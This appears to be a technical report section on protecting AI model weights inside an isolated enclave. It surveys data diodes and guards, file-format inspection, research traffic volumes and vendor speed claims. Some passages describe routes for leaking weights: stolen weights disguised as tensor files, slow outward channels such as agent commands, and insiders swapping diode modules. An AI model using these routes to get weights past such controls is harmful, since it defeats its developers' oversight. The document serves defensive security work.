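Training metrics are the easiest case. A record might hold a run number, a step count and the loss (a measure of the model's error). Many programs write such records in JSON, a simple text format. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the body that standardises internet protocols, defines a language for describing and constraining JSON documents. A schema could require a loss between 0 and 20 with at most three decimal places and forbid any field not on the list. The loss could then take only 20,001 values, which leaves less room for hidden data than an ordinary 64-bit number, which has about 18 billion billion possible bit patterns.

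Source code has a strict grammar too, but the grammar reveals little about what a program does. A guard can confirm that a file is valid Python, strip out the comments and regenerate the code in a standard layout, but the result may still delete a dataset when it runs. Removing active content is the best defence for documents, but it cannot work for source code, which consists entirely of active content. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s also implies that no general procedure can predict the behaviour of every possible program. The guard can check for a signature showing that the developer's own staff or tools reviewed and tested the code, but the developer must then rely on that review.

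A container image packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs. It consists of layers of archives, often with thousands of files, which the guard has to unpack before it can test the contents. Many of these files are compiled programs, which are harder to analyse than source code. The guard could compare each file with a list of approved ones. A developer could also send in the source code and build the image inside the cluster, but would still need to bring in the compiler and other tools.

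Parquet is a file format for large tables, often used for training data. It stores each column separately, usually compressed, with a description of the column types. A guard could decompress the columns, check that each value matches its column's type, and write a new file. This would remove malformed structures that might exploit bugs in the software reading the file. It would not find poisoned examples, because they can be valid, grammatical text. A column of raw bytes can also hold images or other files, which the guard would have to inspect as well.

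Tensors are the arrays of numbers that AI software uses for inputs, intermediate results and weights. A simple tensor file has a short header followed by the numbers, so it is much easier to parse than a Word document. If the header declares an array of 4,096 by 4,096 whole numbers of 8 bits each, exactly 16,777,216 bytes must follow, and the guard can reject a file with even one extra byte. Some other model formats, notably those based on Python's pickle, can carry instructions that run when a program loads the file. A guard should either refuse these files or first have them converted to plain arrays in a confined environment.

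Every possible byte is a valid 8-bit number, so a block of stolen weights is a well-formed tensor file. No format rule distinguishes it from a legitimate result of the same shape. About 60,000 such blocks would hold the whole example model.

Tensors seem to fit NIST's category of unstructured data, which includes data whose structure does not help in writing rules about how sensitive the content is. NIST's examples are images, video, audio and text, which a human reviewer can look at or listen to, but a reviewer who opens a tensor sees millions of numbers. Conversion does little to help, because rounding the numbers would destroy a message hidden in their last digits, but stolen weights would remain useful even after rounding to 4 bits. The safest policy is probably to let no tensors out and to keep the software that needs them inside the enclave.

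There is little public guidance on inspecting these formats. The publications that NSA lists online up to June 2019 include inspection guides for Office files, PDF, web pages, email and many image types. Its guide to image metadata covers the risks of attack, hidden data and accidental disclosure for each component. No title on the list mentions Parquet, tensors or container images, although newer guidance could exist out of public view. Research organisations may be poorly served in general. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, observed that the US national laboratories have different problems from the typical CDS customer.

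### Checking a grammar in hardware

A strict grammar is simple enough to check with a circuit. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, by Cliche, Brock and colleagues, describes a JSON validator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The validator uses a pushdown automaton, a machine that reads a message one symbol at a time and uses a stack as memory. For example, an opening bracket can add an entry to the stack and the matching closing bracket can remove it, so a message with mismatched brackets fails.

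Software generates the circuit from a formal description of the grammar, and engineers can produce validators for other formats the same way. The designers intend the hardware to keep enforcing its rules even if malware takes over the ordinary processor beside it.

For their test, Cliche and colleagues ran two virtual machines (separate computers simulated in software) on one development board and sent messages between them through two validators, one for each direction. The messages ranged from 1 to 1,472 bytes, and the team repeated each measurement ten times. Throughput reached 10 megabits per second with the grammar check switched on. The check reduced throughput by at most 28%, which implies a speed of only about 14 megabits per second without it. Most of the time therefore seems to have been spent moving small messages around the board. The team's earlier parser had reached 24 megabits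 per second.

At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte of JSON would take more than nine days to check. That speed would handle about 6,000 200-byte metric records a second if the sender bundled them into larger messages. The experiment used only one type of board at one clock speed, so it does not show how fast such circuits could become. It also does not show how reliably the validator catches hostile input, because the speed tests used only valid JSON.

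Running many validators in parallel would be faster, but NIST warns that parallel filters for one type of data tend to create ways for data to bypass a filter. To prevent this, a developer would have to duplicate the complete pipeline and show that every message goes through one of the copies.

### What the public record leaves out

The detailed Raise the Bar requirements are not public. NSA keeps its standards and filtering guidance on Intelink, a US government information-sharing service that companies without government access cannot use. Adam gives the titles and version numbers of several documents, including version 4.1 of the design requirements from July 2022. Owl Cyber Defense describes the laboratory assessment as unusually opaque, even for government testing. An AI developer can therefore learn the principles from NIST and the Australian guide, but would probably need a government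 sponsor to see the tests or the weaknesses they uncovered.

Reliable speed figures are also scarce. The Air Force Research Laboratory lists a function for extremely large files in its fact sheet for X-ARBITOR but gives no transfer rate. Forcepoint, a maker of guards, claims 9 gigabytes per second for large files in its sales material. Cliche and colleagues doubt that another maker's figure of 10 gigabits per second includes any content filtering. They also cite an experimental hardware filter that reached 3 gigabits per second, but it looked inside only those packets that had failed a header check. A guard's speed figure means little unless the maker also states the file type and which filters were running.

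## How much data does frontier research move, and in which direction?

How fast a diode or guard has to be depends on what researchers send through it. Much of the public evidence comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, whose engineers have published measurements from their production clusters. Reports on open models and a few storage studies provide more. Nobody seems to have published sizes for some kinds of traffic, such as metrics and evaluation transcripts, so the figures for those are estimates with stated assumptions.

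### From size to transfer time

One formula covers every case:

time = number of bits ÷ usable rate

A text dataset of 15 trillion tokens, stored at 4 bytes each, would occupy 60 terabytes, or 480 terabits. Moving it over a link with a usable rate of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) would take 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours.

A one-way link's usable rate is lower than its advertised rate because some of the capacity goes to erasure coding, which adds extra packets so that the receiver can rebuild lost ones. If a fifth of all packets were extra, the same dataset would take nearly 17 hours to transfer.

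Other losses can be far larger. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes ByteDance clusters reading model files from distant data centers over connections with about 60 Gbps available. Reading 2.6 terabytes took just over two hours, or less than 3 Gbps. The software requested thousands of tiny pieces and waited about a tenth of a second for each round trip, while other tasks competed for the same capacity. Copying the files ahead of time in large blocks cut the delay by about 71% for that model. Clusters behind a diode have to receive files ahead of time anyway, because the sender has to push whole files.

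### Training data arrives as a bulk load

Fifteen trillion tokens is mid-sized for a current text dataset. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 10.6 trillion for one model, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) presents an open collection of 24 trillion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for the main training stage of SmolLM3, an open model, at 32 terabytes, assuming 4 bytes per token. Ordinary English text takes up about the same space as its tokens, since a token covers roughly four characters, at one byte each.

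Measured datasets are somewhat smaller. ByteDance's large text model uses about 20 terabytes, the top of the range that *Beyond Throughput* (Zheng, 2025) gives for language-model training. Even the 24 trillion tokens of Essential-Web would cross a 10 Gbps link in 21 hours. Datasets for the last stages of training are smaller still. SmolLM3's post-training data, used to train the model to follow instructions, come to about 150 gigabytes, which would take two minutes to transfer at the same rate.

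Video is much bulkier. Chen and colleagues report about 6 petabytes (6,000 terabytes) of data for a ByteDance model trained on text, images, audio and video. If a frontier developer collected 10 petabytes, loading it would take 93 days at 10 Gbps or 9 days at 100 Gbps.

Those figures assume that the video stays compressed. ByteDance's engineers decided against converting the video to the model's input format in advance, because that format takes 50 to 100 times as much space. Their 6 petabytes would become at least 300, which would take about nine months to transfer at 100 Gbps. A guard that decodes video to remove hidden content would therefore have to compress it again before sending it on. Software inside the cluster would then have to decode video that originally came from outside, and a flaw in that decoder could give an attacker a way in.

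Delays in bulk loads do little harm, because a developer knows weeks ahead that it will need a dataset. The developer could even carry the data in on disks, provided the disks never leave.

Screening may take longer than the transfer. Thiergart and colleagues require human review as well as automated detection before outside data leave the staging area. Sixty terabytes of text is about 20 billion pages, which would take a thousand reviewers 38 years to read at a page a minute each without stopping. People could check only samples and whatever the software flags, so nearly all the text would enter with automated screening alone.

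After the first load, a developer needs only additions and corrections. Replacing all 60 terabytes every month would require an average of about 185 megabits per second (Mbps), and most updates would presumably be smaller.

### Code arrives many times a day

*BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) studied how training jobs start on a ByteDance cluster. The container images are 25 to 40 gigabytes each. The largest would cross a 10 Gbps link in 32 seconds, while a large job there typically takes six or seven minutes to start.

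Approval time is a harder constraint than link speed. One job on 4,864 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) went through 26 full startups and six partial ones, which the engineers call hot updates, in 21 hours. Ten of the full startups were for debugging. If those ten and the six hot updates all needed new code, a change would have arrived every 79 minutes on average. A guard that held each change for a day's review would make this way of working impossible, however fast the link was.

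The same cluster received more than 28,000 jobs in one week, or one every 22 seconds. If each job fetched a fresh 40-gigabyte image from outside, the traffic would average about 15 Gbps. Storing approved images inside the boundary removes almost all of it, since only changed images have to cross. Each job still needs its settings and perhaps some new source code. At an assumed 100 kilobytes per job, that comes to 400 megabytes a day, which a link can easily carry. But the guard would have to process 4,000 separate submissions a day, too many for people to review each one by hand.

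ByteDance's engineers also install fast-changing libraries when a job starts, because rebuilding the image each time would be slow. The owner of a Weight Enclave would have to test and sign those libraries beforehand and keep them in the internal mirror.

### Checkpoints are many times larger than the weights

A checkpoint lets training resume after a failure. Besides the weights, it contains the optimizer state, which is the set of running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter. *TierCheck* (2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter for a common way of training, only two of which are for the working copy of the weights. A checkpoint of the example model is therefore 14 terabytes, fourteen times the size of the finished weights.

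Other figures are fairly close. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses 15 terabytes for a model of this size and attributes 13.2 of them to the optimizer.

Sources agree less about how often developers save a checkpoint. MLCommons estimated the frequency from Meta's report of 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 processors, assuming that a developer wants about 20 checkpoints between failures. For a cluster of 100,000 processors, this gives a checkpoint every minute and a half, or more than 14 petabytes a day.

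*Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) examines more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs on systems made by VAST Data, the storage company where Lockwood works. One model of about 800 billion parameters saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes, and each took about 3.6 minutes to write. Lockwood infers that machines save often to their own disks and copy only some of these checkpoints to shared storage. He estimated model sizes from checkpoint sizes, assuming 14 bytes per parameter, although he elsewhere suggests 16 as a rule of thumb. ByteDance's published checkpoint intervals range from roughly half an hour to two hours, which supports the slower pace for shared storage.

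Sending the example model's checkpoint out of the cluster every 40 minutes would use about 47 Gbps continuously, and each checkpoint would contain everything needed to steal the model. Recovering from failures doesn't require sending checkpoints out, because they can be stored in the same building as the processors.

### Gradients and weight updates

During training, the heaviest traffic is between processors. Groups of processors work on different batches of data, and each group calculates gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. The groups must combine their gradients before the next step. Guo and Tomlinson classify this as traffic within the data center, where it comes in sharp bursts.

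For the example model, one full set of gradients at 2 bytes each would be 2 terabytes. ByteDance's large text model completes a training step in about eight seconds. Sending one set of gradients across a boundary at every step would require about 1,900 Gbps to keep that pace, and a 10 Gbps link would need 27 minutes per step. These are estimates, and engineers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, but ordinary training has to keep its processors on one side of a slow boundary.

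Reinforcement learning adds another large flow. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts (called rollouts), and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers often use some GPUs to generate rollouts and others to train, so the training GPUs must keep sending new weights to the rollout GPUs. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), training a model with 8 billion parameters means sending about 16 gigabytes to each rollout worker at every step, and the amount grows in proportion to the model's size. For the example model, it would be a terabyte per copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that the rollouts coming back typically need much less bandwidth.

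These updates can be shrunk because a single training step changes most weights so little that their rounded values stay the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) presents a method that sends only the values that differ. *SparseRL-Sync* claims roughly a hundredfold saving with no loss of information, which would reduce the example model's update to about 10 gigabytes. Smaller updates could matter for training across several sites. Within one enclave, security doesn't require them, because trainers and rollout workers can share a fast internal network. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such an arrangement, with weights passing directly from one group of GPUs to the other.

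### Agents that act outside the enclave

Some rollouts involve more than text. A model learning to program, for instance, writes a command, a separate computer runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. The computer and its files form the environment.

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of training on clusters at Alibaba, another Chinese technology company. A programming task takes 30 to 50 turns, and each exchange between model and environment carries a few kilobytes to a few megabytes. In one test, 32 GPUs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 128 attempts per step, and a step without environment failures lasted 366 seconds on average. At 40 turns per attempt, that is 14 exchanges a second, which would need about 1 Mbps at 10 kilobytes per exchange or about 110 Mbps at a megabyte per exchange.

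Whether this traffic crosses a boundary depends on where the environments run. An agent writes new code at every turn, so that code cannot meet the Weight Enclave's rule on testing and signing. If the environments ran on the wider SL5 Network, where the draft places other AI-written experiments, commands would flow out of the enclave and results back in.

Commands are usually short. If each were 2 kilobytes, the test would send out only about 0.2 Mbps. Gao and colleagues also trained a much larger model on more than 3,000 GPUs, and if traffic grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, outward traffic would reach about 20 Mbps. That would be enough to send out the example model in under five days. The developer would also have to ensure that each message contained only the new command, because resending the whole conversation at every turn would multiply the volume.

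The guard would also add delay. If it held each message for one second in each direction, a 40-turn attempt would take 80 seconds longer. Training can absorb some of this. Gao and colleagues let each attempt proceed at its own pace, so a slow environment does not hold up the others, and they let rollout workers use slightly outdated weights. Their environments already cause uneven delays, with failures about once in every ten steps, and steps with failures averaged 513 seconds. Training therefore seems able to tolerate a few extra seconds per turn, but not a human check on every command.

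Developers could instead build the environments inside the enclave, on separate machines that have no access to the weights. This would eliminate the outward flow, but the enclave's owner would have to allow unsigned code close to the weights. Developers will have to choose between these risks, and their choice affects the outward volume more than any other item in this inventory.

### Activations are the bulkiest research product

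Interpretability researchers study activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Activations take up far more space than the text. Mellum2, a fairly small model, represents each token at each layer as 2,304 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one layer's activations for one token take up 4.6 kilobytes, more than a thousand times the 4 bytes that the token takes up.

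For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind built interpretability tools for open models of up to 27 billion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data. Google DeepMind does not break that figure down, but activations probably make up most of it, since the tools are trained on them. Moving 110 petabytes at 100 Gbps would take 102 days.

The finished tools can also be large. The project trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total, as many as the example model has. To let a file of that size through, a guard would have to allow an array of numbers as big as the model's weights. Interpretability researchers would therefore have to work inside the enclave, as the draft SL5 Standard requires, and send out written findings and charts.

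### Evaluation: terabytes or a table of scores

Where ByteDance tests its models during training greatly affects how much data moves between sites. At regular intervals, separate clusters load a recent checkpoint and run benchmarks on it. These clusters are often in another data center, because the tests work well on older hardware that the company installs wherever it finds power and space. For one large model, each evaluation reads about 2.6 terabytes from the remote site and produces results that round to zero gigabytes. If the same test ran next to the training cluster, only those results would have to leave.

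The company ran 3,589 of these evaluations in 30 days, nearly 120 a day, and they exposed 156 serious declines in model quality. Chen and colleagues estimate that late results wasted 2.6 million GPU-hours, because training continued on models that had already gone wrong. If the cluster is isolated, the software that can stop or rewind training should therefore run inside the cluster and read the scores directly, while people outside can receive them later.

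Scores don't show why a model failed, so researchers also read transcripts. If an evaluation has 1,000 agent runs of 500,000 tokens each, its transcripts fill 2 gigabytes, and 120 such evaluations a day produce 240 gigabytes. Replacing each transcript with a 200-byte record would reduce an evaluation to 200 kilobytes. Transcripts can also be used to distill the model, so researchers inside the cluster might release only a selected 1% of them, or 2.4 gigabytes a day.

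Metrics follow the same pattern. A cluster of 20,000 GPUs in 2,500 servers would produce 4.3 terabytes of raw metrics a day if each server reported 1,000 measurements every ten seconds, at 200 bytes per measurement. That is more than four times the size of the example model. Software inside the cluster could reduce this to 288 megabytes a day by averaging each measurement across all the servers and sending the result once a minute.

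Debugging can produce even more data. ByteDance's engineers sometimes save logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, after every training step. For their large text model, this comes to about 2 gigabytes per server per step, which would be about a terabyte every eight seconds on 4,000 GPUs with eight to a server. Logits are especially useful for copying a model's behaviour, so they should stay inside the cluster even when somebody urgently needs to find a fault.

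The outward flow is therefore small only if software inside the enclave does most of the summarizing first. With the assumptions above, averaged metrics, scores and sampled transcripts come to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or 0.25 Mbps on average. At that rate, sending a file the size of the example model would take about a year. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It also leaves out user traffic, shipments of finished weights, and the commands of agents working outside the enclave. At 20 Mbps, those commands would be 80 times the estimated flow.

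Aggregation discards details, which is a problem for researchers because they often don't know in advance which ones will matter. An engineer diagnosing a fault on one server needs that server's own readings, and would have to go inside to see them or ask for a special release.

### Inventory of research data flows

When a size depends on the model, the table gives the size for the example model. "Est." marks a figure that rests on the assumptions above, and all the tolerable delays are estimates.

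| Material | Size | How often | Direction at the enclave boundary | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text training data | 20–100 TB | One bulk load, then updates | In | Days to weeks |
| Images, audio and video | 6 PB reported; 10 PB est. | One bulk load, then updates | In | Weeks |
| Container images | 25–40 GB each | When approved software changes | In | Hours |
| Code changes and job settings | 100 KB per job (est.) | Up to 4,000 jobs a day | In | Minutes to an hour |
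| Full checkpoints | 14–16 TB each | Every half hour to two hours | Stay inside | Minutes |
| Gradients | 2 TB per step (est.) | Every few seconds | Stay inside | Well under a second |
| Weight updates to rollout workers | 1 TB per copy, or about 10 GB compressed (est.) | Every training step | Stay inside | Seconds to minutes |
| Activations | Up to 110 PB per project, for smaller models | During interpretability work | Stay inside | Not applicable |
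| Logits | 1 TB per step (est.) | While debugging | Stay inside | Not applicable |
| Agents' commands, if environments are outside | 20 Mbps at 3,000 GPUs (est.) | Continuous | Out | Seconds |
| Environments' replies, if environments are outside | 0.1–10 Gbps at 3,000 GPUs (est.) | Continuous | In | Seconds |
| Raw metrics | 4.3 TB a day (est.) | Continuous | Stay inside | Seconds |
| Averaged metrics | 0.3 GB a day (est.) | Every minute | Out | Minutes |
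| Full evaluation transcripts | 240 GB a day (est.) | About 120 evaluations a day | Stay inside | Hours |
| Sampled transcripts | 2.4 GB a day (est.) | Daily | Out | A day |
| Evaluation scores | 0.2 MB per evaluation (est.) | About 120 evaluations a day | Out | Minutes to hours |

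## How fast are the diodes and guards that can be bought today?

Three makers advertise one-way hardware at 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), while the best public figure for a guard on the US Baseline List is just over 9 Gbps. These numbers measure different things, so a buyer needs to know which kind of speed a maker is quoting:

- The line rate is the speed at which bits travel along the fibre.
- The file transfer rate counts only data that end up in a complete file on the far side.
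- The inspected rate counts only files that have also passed a guard's filters.

### From line rate to complete files

Repair data and packet headers take up some of a link's capacity. Lidi, an open-source diode program, adds 10% repair data to every transfer by default, according to *Performance and fiability parameters*, the manual for one version. That leaves about 8.7 Gbps for files on a 10 Gbps link, or 9 Gbps if the network accepts packets of 9,000 bytes instead of 1,500. One processor thread can encode and send up to 3 Gbps, so filling the link takes four threads.

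The receiving computer can lose much more. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) measured packet loss on ordinary fibre equipment and tested three existing programs, including Lidi. Most packets were lost because the receiving program processed them too slowly, and the losses often came in clusters. A sender behind a diode cannot detect the loss and slow down, so Lidi's developers advise users to measure the speed the network can sustain and then cap the sender's speed.

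Fast file transfer is difficult even over a two-way connection. *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION* (2026) describes a system for moving research data between sites. Its engineers had to tune the transfer software, the operating system and the storage before a single file could use the full speed of their link. A developer who buys a 100 Gbps diode should expect similar work on both sides of it.

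### Three products at 100 Gbps

Owl Cyber Defense claims the highest speed for transferring complete files. Its Talon Torrent is a sending card and a receiving card joined by a fibre. The company's brochure *Next-Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025) advertises file transfer at up to 100 Gbps and names AI training data as a use. However, the brochure's hardware table gives the same figure as "diode card throughput", for a system that fills two servers. The table also lists two versions that fit in one box, one at up to 50 Gbps and one at up to 10 Gbps. The company's data sheet for a one-box appliance, *Owl Talon Torrent 1U Data Diode* (2025), gives only the 10 Gbps figure.

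When Owl Cyber Defense (2025) launched the product, its chief technology officer cautioned that actual performance depends on the installation, including how efficiently data reach the diode. At 100 Gbps, the sending server would have to supply 12.5 gigabytes per second.

The Talon Torrent is a protocol filtering diode, which ends the sender's protocol, checks the data's format and rebuilds the data in hardware. Owl Cyber Defense announced in *U.S. Government Verifies Owl Talon Torrent as Approved Protocol Filtering Diode* (2026) that the product had passed a US government evaluation, but the company published no measured speed. Checking a protocol also takes much less work than checking a file.

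Patton's 100-gigabit data diode is a small optical module that plugs into standard network equipment. Its 100 Gbps is a line rate, the total of four 25 Gbps channels (*FiberPlex QSFX-100DD 100 Gigabit QSFP Data Diode Module for Uni-Directional Cyber Security*). The module carries UDP traffic, and the buyer has to provide software that turns files into packets and back. Patton (2026) opened pre-orders in January and expected to deliver in April, but the product page lists the module only for pre-order, so it may not be shipping yet. In May, Patton (2026) described its 10-gigabit modules as NSA-listed but did not say the same of the 100-gigabit one.

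Garland Technology's *1U Hardware Data Diode* has four pairs of ports, each passing 100 Gbps in one direction. It is mainly meant for copying network traffic to monitoring tools without letting those tools send anything back. It has no software or settings, which leaves little to attack, but it does not recover lost packets. A missing packet is often acceptable in monitoring but not in a software update, so an AI developer would have to add proxies on both sides to send updates through it.

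### The 10-gigabit products

Buyers have more choice at 10 Gbps, and the diodes have stronger certificates. NATO's *Sentyron DataDiode EAL7+ 1/10 Gbps (FDDV3)* lists 1 and 10 Gbps versions of Fox Crypto's diode, which is now called Sentyron. Arbit (2025) gives the data rate of its receiving module as "10GbE", the name of the Ethernet standard, so this is also a line rate. Both diodes have EAL7+ certificates.

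Certification is lagging behind speed, as it did in 2018. That year, BAE Systems' *Data Diode* came in versions of 100 megabits per second (Mbps), 1 Gbps and 10 Gbps, but its EAL7+ certificate and US baseline listing covered only the two slower ones. Today, none of the three makers advertises an EAL7+ certificate for its 100-gigabit hardware.

Some products fall between the two classes, including Owl's 50 Gbps version. The CybersecTools directory entry *Sphyrna NGXS AGW-200* describes another, a Canadian gateway with 25 Gbps ports and a maximum throughput of 20 Gbps. If the entry is accurate, the gateway can carry data at no more than four-fifths of its line rate.

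OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Diode X* scans files with up to 20 antivirus engines and rebuilds them before they cross the diode. The basic model runs at 100 Mbps, and buyers can upgrade it to 1 Gbps or order a 10 Gbps version on larger servers. OPSWAT publishes a tested delay of 0.6 milliseconds for TCP traffic but no speed for files that go through all the scanning.

Comparison pages from competitors and resellers need checking against the makers' own documents. Owl Cyber Defense's *Why High-Assurance Environments Choose Owl Data Diodes* lists 100 Gbps for its own range and 10 Gbps for Everfox and OPSWAT. The 100 Gbps applies only to Owl's two-server system. OPSWAT's data sheet supports its 10 Gbps figure, but Owl cites no source for the Everfox figure, and Everfox's product page for its diode, *Infinite Security, One Data Flow*, gives no speed. Owl's page also lists an EAL4+ certificate, but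 that certificate belongs to the module behind its 1 Gbps Talon One card.

### The best public figures for guards

High Speed Guard, an Everfox product on the Baseline List, has the highest published speed claim. Everfox's *High Speed Guard* (2025) reports more than 9 Gbps on a 10 Gbps network. That speed requires a file-streaming protocol that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and its partners designed for maximum performance. With an ordinary drop box, a folder where users leave files, the guard moves 1.8 to 3 terabytes an hour, or 4 to 6.7 Gbps.

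Everfox does not state which filters were running in either case, and customers write their own inspection rules for this guard. The guard might reach 9 Gbps when it checks little more than each file's header but be far slower when it unpacks every archive.

A reseller's page, SoftwareOne's *Everfox High Speed Guard*, misstates the figure as 9 gigabytes per second, or 72 Gbps, which is more than a 10 Gbps network can carry. Everfox grew out of Forcepoint's government business, so the 9 gigabytes per second in Forcepoint's sales material is probably the same mistake.

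Guards can move files much more slowly than network streams. In a 2019 data sheet for Data Guard, Forcepoint lists 8.5 Gbps for TCP streams, 6 Gbps for encrypted web traffic and 5 Gbps for UDP, but only "200Gb/hr" for secure file movement. That is 56 Mbps if "Gb" means gigabits, or 440 Mbps if it means gigabytes. Even the higher rate is about 19 times slower than the TCP rate. Some of the difference may come from encryption rather than filtering, because the file service uses Secure Copy, a program that encrypts what it copies.

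Everfox's *High Speed Verifier for Turnkey (HSV-T) Applications* (2025) describes a card that verifies data at 1 Gbps, a hundred times the speed Cliche and colleagues measured for their JSON validator. The card checks simple data at full speed, but Everfox warns that small packets or complex protocols may slow it down, so checking data in hardware does not guarantee a higher speed.

| Product | Stated speed | What the figure measures | Qualification |
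|---|---|---|---|
| Owl Cyber Defense Talon Torrent, two servers | Up to 100 Gbps | Card throughput, also advertised as file transfer | Depends on the servers and storage |
| Owl Cyber Defense Talon Torrent, faster one-box version | Up to 50 Gbps | Card throughput | Depends on the servers and storage |
| Owl Cyber Defense Talon Torrent, slower one-box version | Up to 10 Gbps | Maximum throughput of the appliance | Uses the same product family name |
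| Patton QSFX-100DD | 100 Gbps | Line rate | Module only, listed for pre-order |
| Garland Technology 1U diode | 100 Gbps on each of four port pairs | Line rate | Built for monitoring traffic |
| Sphyrna AGW-200 | 20 Gbps | Maximum throughput | Figure from CybersecTools, not the maker |
| Fox (Sentyron) DataDiode, in NATO's catalogue | 1 or 10 Gbps | Line rate | EAL7+ |
| Arbit Data Diode | 1 or 10 Gbps | Line rate | EAL7+ |
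| OPSWAT Diode X | 100 Mbps, 1 Gbps or 10 Gbps | Platform speed | No rate given for scanned files |
| Everfox Data Diode | None stated | – | Owl's comparison page gives 10 Gbps |
| Everfox High Speed Guard, streaming | Over 9 Gbps | Transfer through the guard | Needs a special protocol; filters not stated |
| Everfox High Speed Guard, drop box | 4–6.7 Gbps | File transfer through the guard | Filters not stated |
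| Forcepoint Data Guard, files | 0.06 or 0.44 Gbps | File transfer through the guard | 2019 figure with an unclear unit |
| Everfox HSV-T | 1 Gbps | Data checked in hardware | May fall with complex protocols |

Nobody seems to have published an independent speed test of any of these products. Story and den Besten tested free software, and government evaluations and Common Criteria certificates address security. A useful benchmark would run continuously for a day with a realistic mix of file sizes, and would report the filters used and how many files arrived intact. File sizes matter because, along with the firewall's design, they limit the speed achievable through ordinary firewalls, according to *End-to-End Data Movement* (2025).

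### Why inspection slows a transfer down

A guard needs processor time to parse each field in a file, and compressed files grow when the guard decompresses them. If a table expands to four times its compressed size, a guard that can examine 4 Gbps of uncompressed data can accept only 1 Gbps of compressed data.

Many checks also need the whole file. The guard cannot verify a signature over a container image, for example, until the last byte has arrived. Suppose a 40-gigabyte image enters at 10 Gbps, the guard inspects it at 1 Gbps, and it leaves at 10 Gbps. These steps take 32, 320 and 32 seconds, or about 6.4 minutes in total. A diode alone could deliver the same file in just over half a minute, because it forwards the first bytes while the rest are still arriving.

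If a guard's filters share one processor and take turns, their times add up, so the combined rate *R* follows from the individual rates:

1/R = 1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃

Three filters that could each run alone at 4, 2 and 1 Gbps have a combined throughput of about 0.57 Gbps when they share a processor. If each filter has its own processor, they can work on different files at the same time, and throughput rises to 1 Gbps, the speed of the slowest filter. These rates are invented, but they show why a redundant second filter can greatly reduce throughput unless the owner also adds hardware.

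Human review before release is slower than any of this. A reviewer who reads a page a minute clears 400 bits per second, so a guard that required people to read everything would need 2.5 million reviewers to pass text at 1 Gbps.

### Research traffic against these speeds

The following table compares the earlier estimates of research traffic with the capacity of a guard that inspects data at 4 Gbps, the low end of Everfox's drop-box claim. The assumed deadlines are two weeks for loading text, four weeks for loading images, audio and video, and one hour for a container image.

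| Flow | Direction | Rate needed | Guards needed at 4 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged metrics, scores and sampled transcripts | Out | 0.25 Mbps | 1 |
| Agents' commands, if environments are outside | Out | 20 Mbps | 1 |
| Code changes and job settings | In | 0.04 Mbps | 1 |
| One 40 GB container image | In | 0.09 Gbps | 1 |
| 100 TB of text | In | 0.66 Gbps | 1 |
| Environments' replies, if environments are outside | In | 0.1–10 Gbps | 1–3 |
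| 10 PB of images, audio and video | In | 33 Gbps | 9 |
| Full checkpoints every 40 minutes | Stay inside | 47 Gbps | 12 |
| Logits from every training step | Stay inside | 1,000 Gbps | 250 |
| Gradients from every training step | Stay inside | 1,900 Gbps | 475 |

One guard would be enough for most of the traffic that has to cross the boundary, although code changes would still need automated approval. Replies from environments might need up to three guards. The delay that guards add to these replies should be acceptable, since Everfox claims delays as low as 1.3 milliseconds for messages and training can tolerate a few seconds.

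Logits and gradients do not fit. A dozen guards could keep up with checkpoints, but those contain the weights and should stay inside anyway.

Images, audio and video are the only inward flow that clearly needs parallel guards, and the estimate of how many depends heavily on guard speed. The same load would need 75 guards at Data Guard's 0.44 Gbps and about 600 at 56 Mbps. No maker in the table publishes a speed for fully decoding and re-encoding video. A 100 Gbps diode running at a third of its stated speed could carry everything, so the one-way link would not be the obstacle. The estimate for text is less sensitive to guard speed, as two guards would be enough at 0.44 Gbps.

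Every product can send data out faster than the research results require. OPSWAT's basic 100 Mbps device has 400 times the capacity needed for metrics, scores and sampled transcripts, and it could carry the example model out in about 22 hours. The owner of a Weight Enclave would have to deliberately slow the outward path.

### What parallel units cost in assurance

Adding units works best when the data come as many separate files. Each guard takes the next file in the queue, so ten guards can approach ten times the speed of one. Extra guards don't speed up the transfer of a single huge archive, because the filters need all of it in one place. The sender would have to split the archive into smaller files that each make sense on their own.

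Each extra inward diode adds fairly little security risk, because even ten diodes that all point into the cluster provide no way out. The owner does have to make sure that they keep pointing inward. Patton sells its sending and receiving modules separately, and both fit the same kind of socket, so an insider could turn an inward link into an outward one by swapping the modules at its two ends.

Extra guards add assessment work. They can share one laboratory evaluation, but each has its own wiring, rules and administrators. NATO's *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE* requires a separate security accreditation for every installation of that diode, even though it is a simpler device than a guard. If each guard had a 1% chance of a serious configuration error each year, and the errors were independent, ten guards would have a 9.6% chance of at least one. An attacker who can choose which guard receives a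 file needs only one of them to be faulty.

Central management reduces this kind of error. Everfox's Administration Server can manage ten or more guards, tracks every change to their settings, and enforces two-person control. The guards are then more likely to have identical rules, but a bad rule or an intruder on that server could affect all of them at once.

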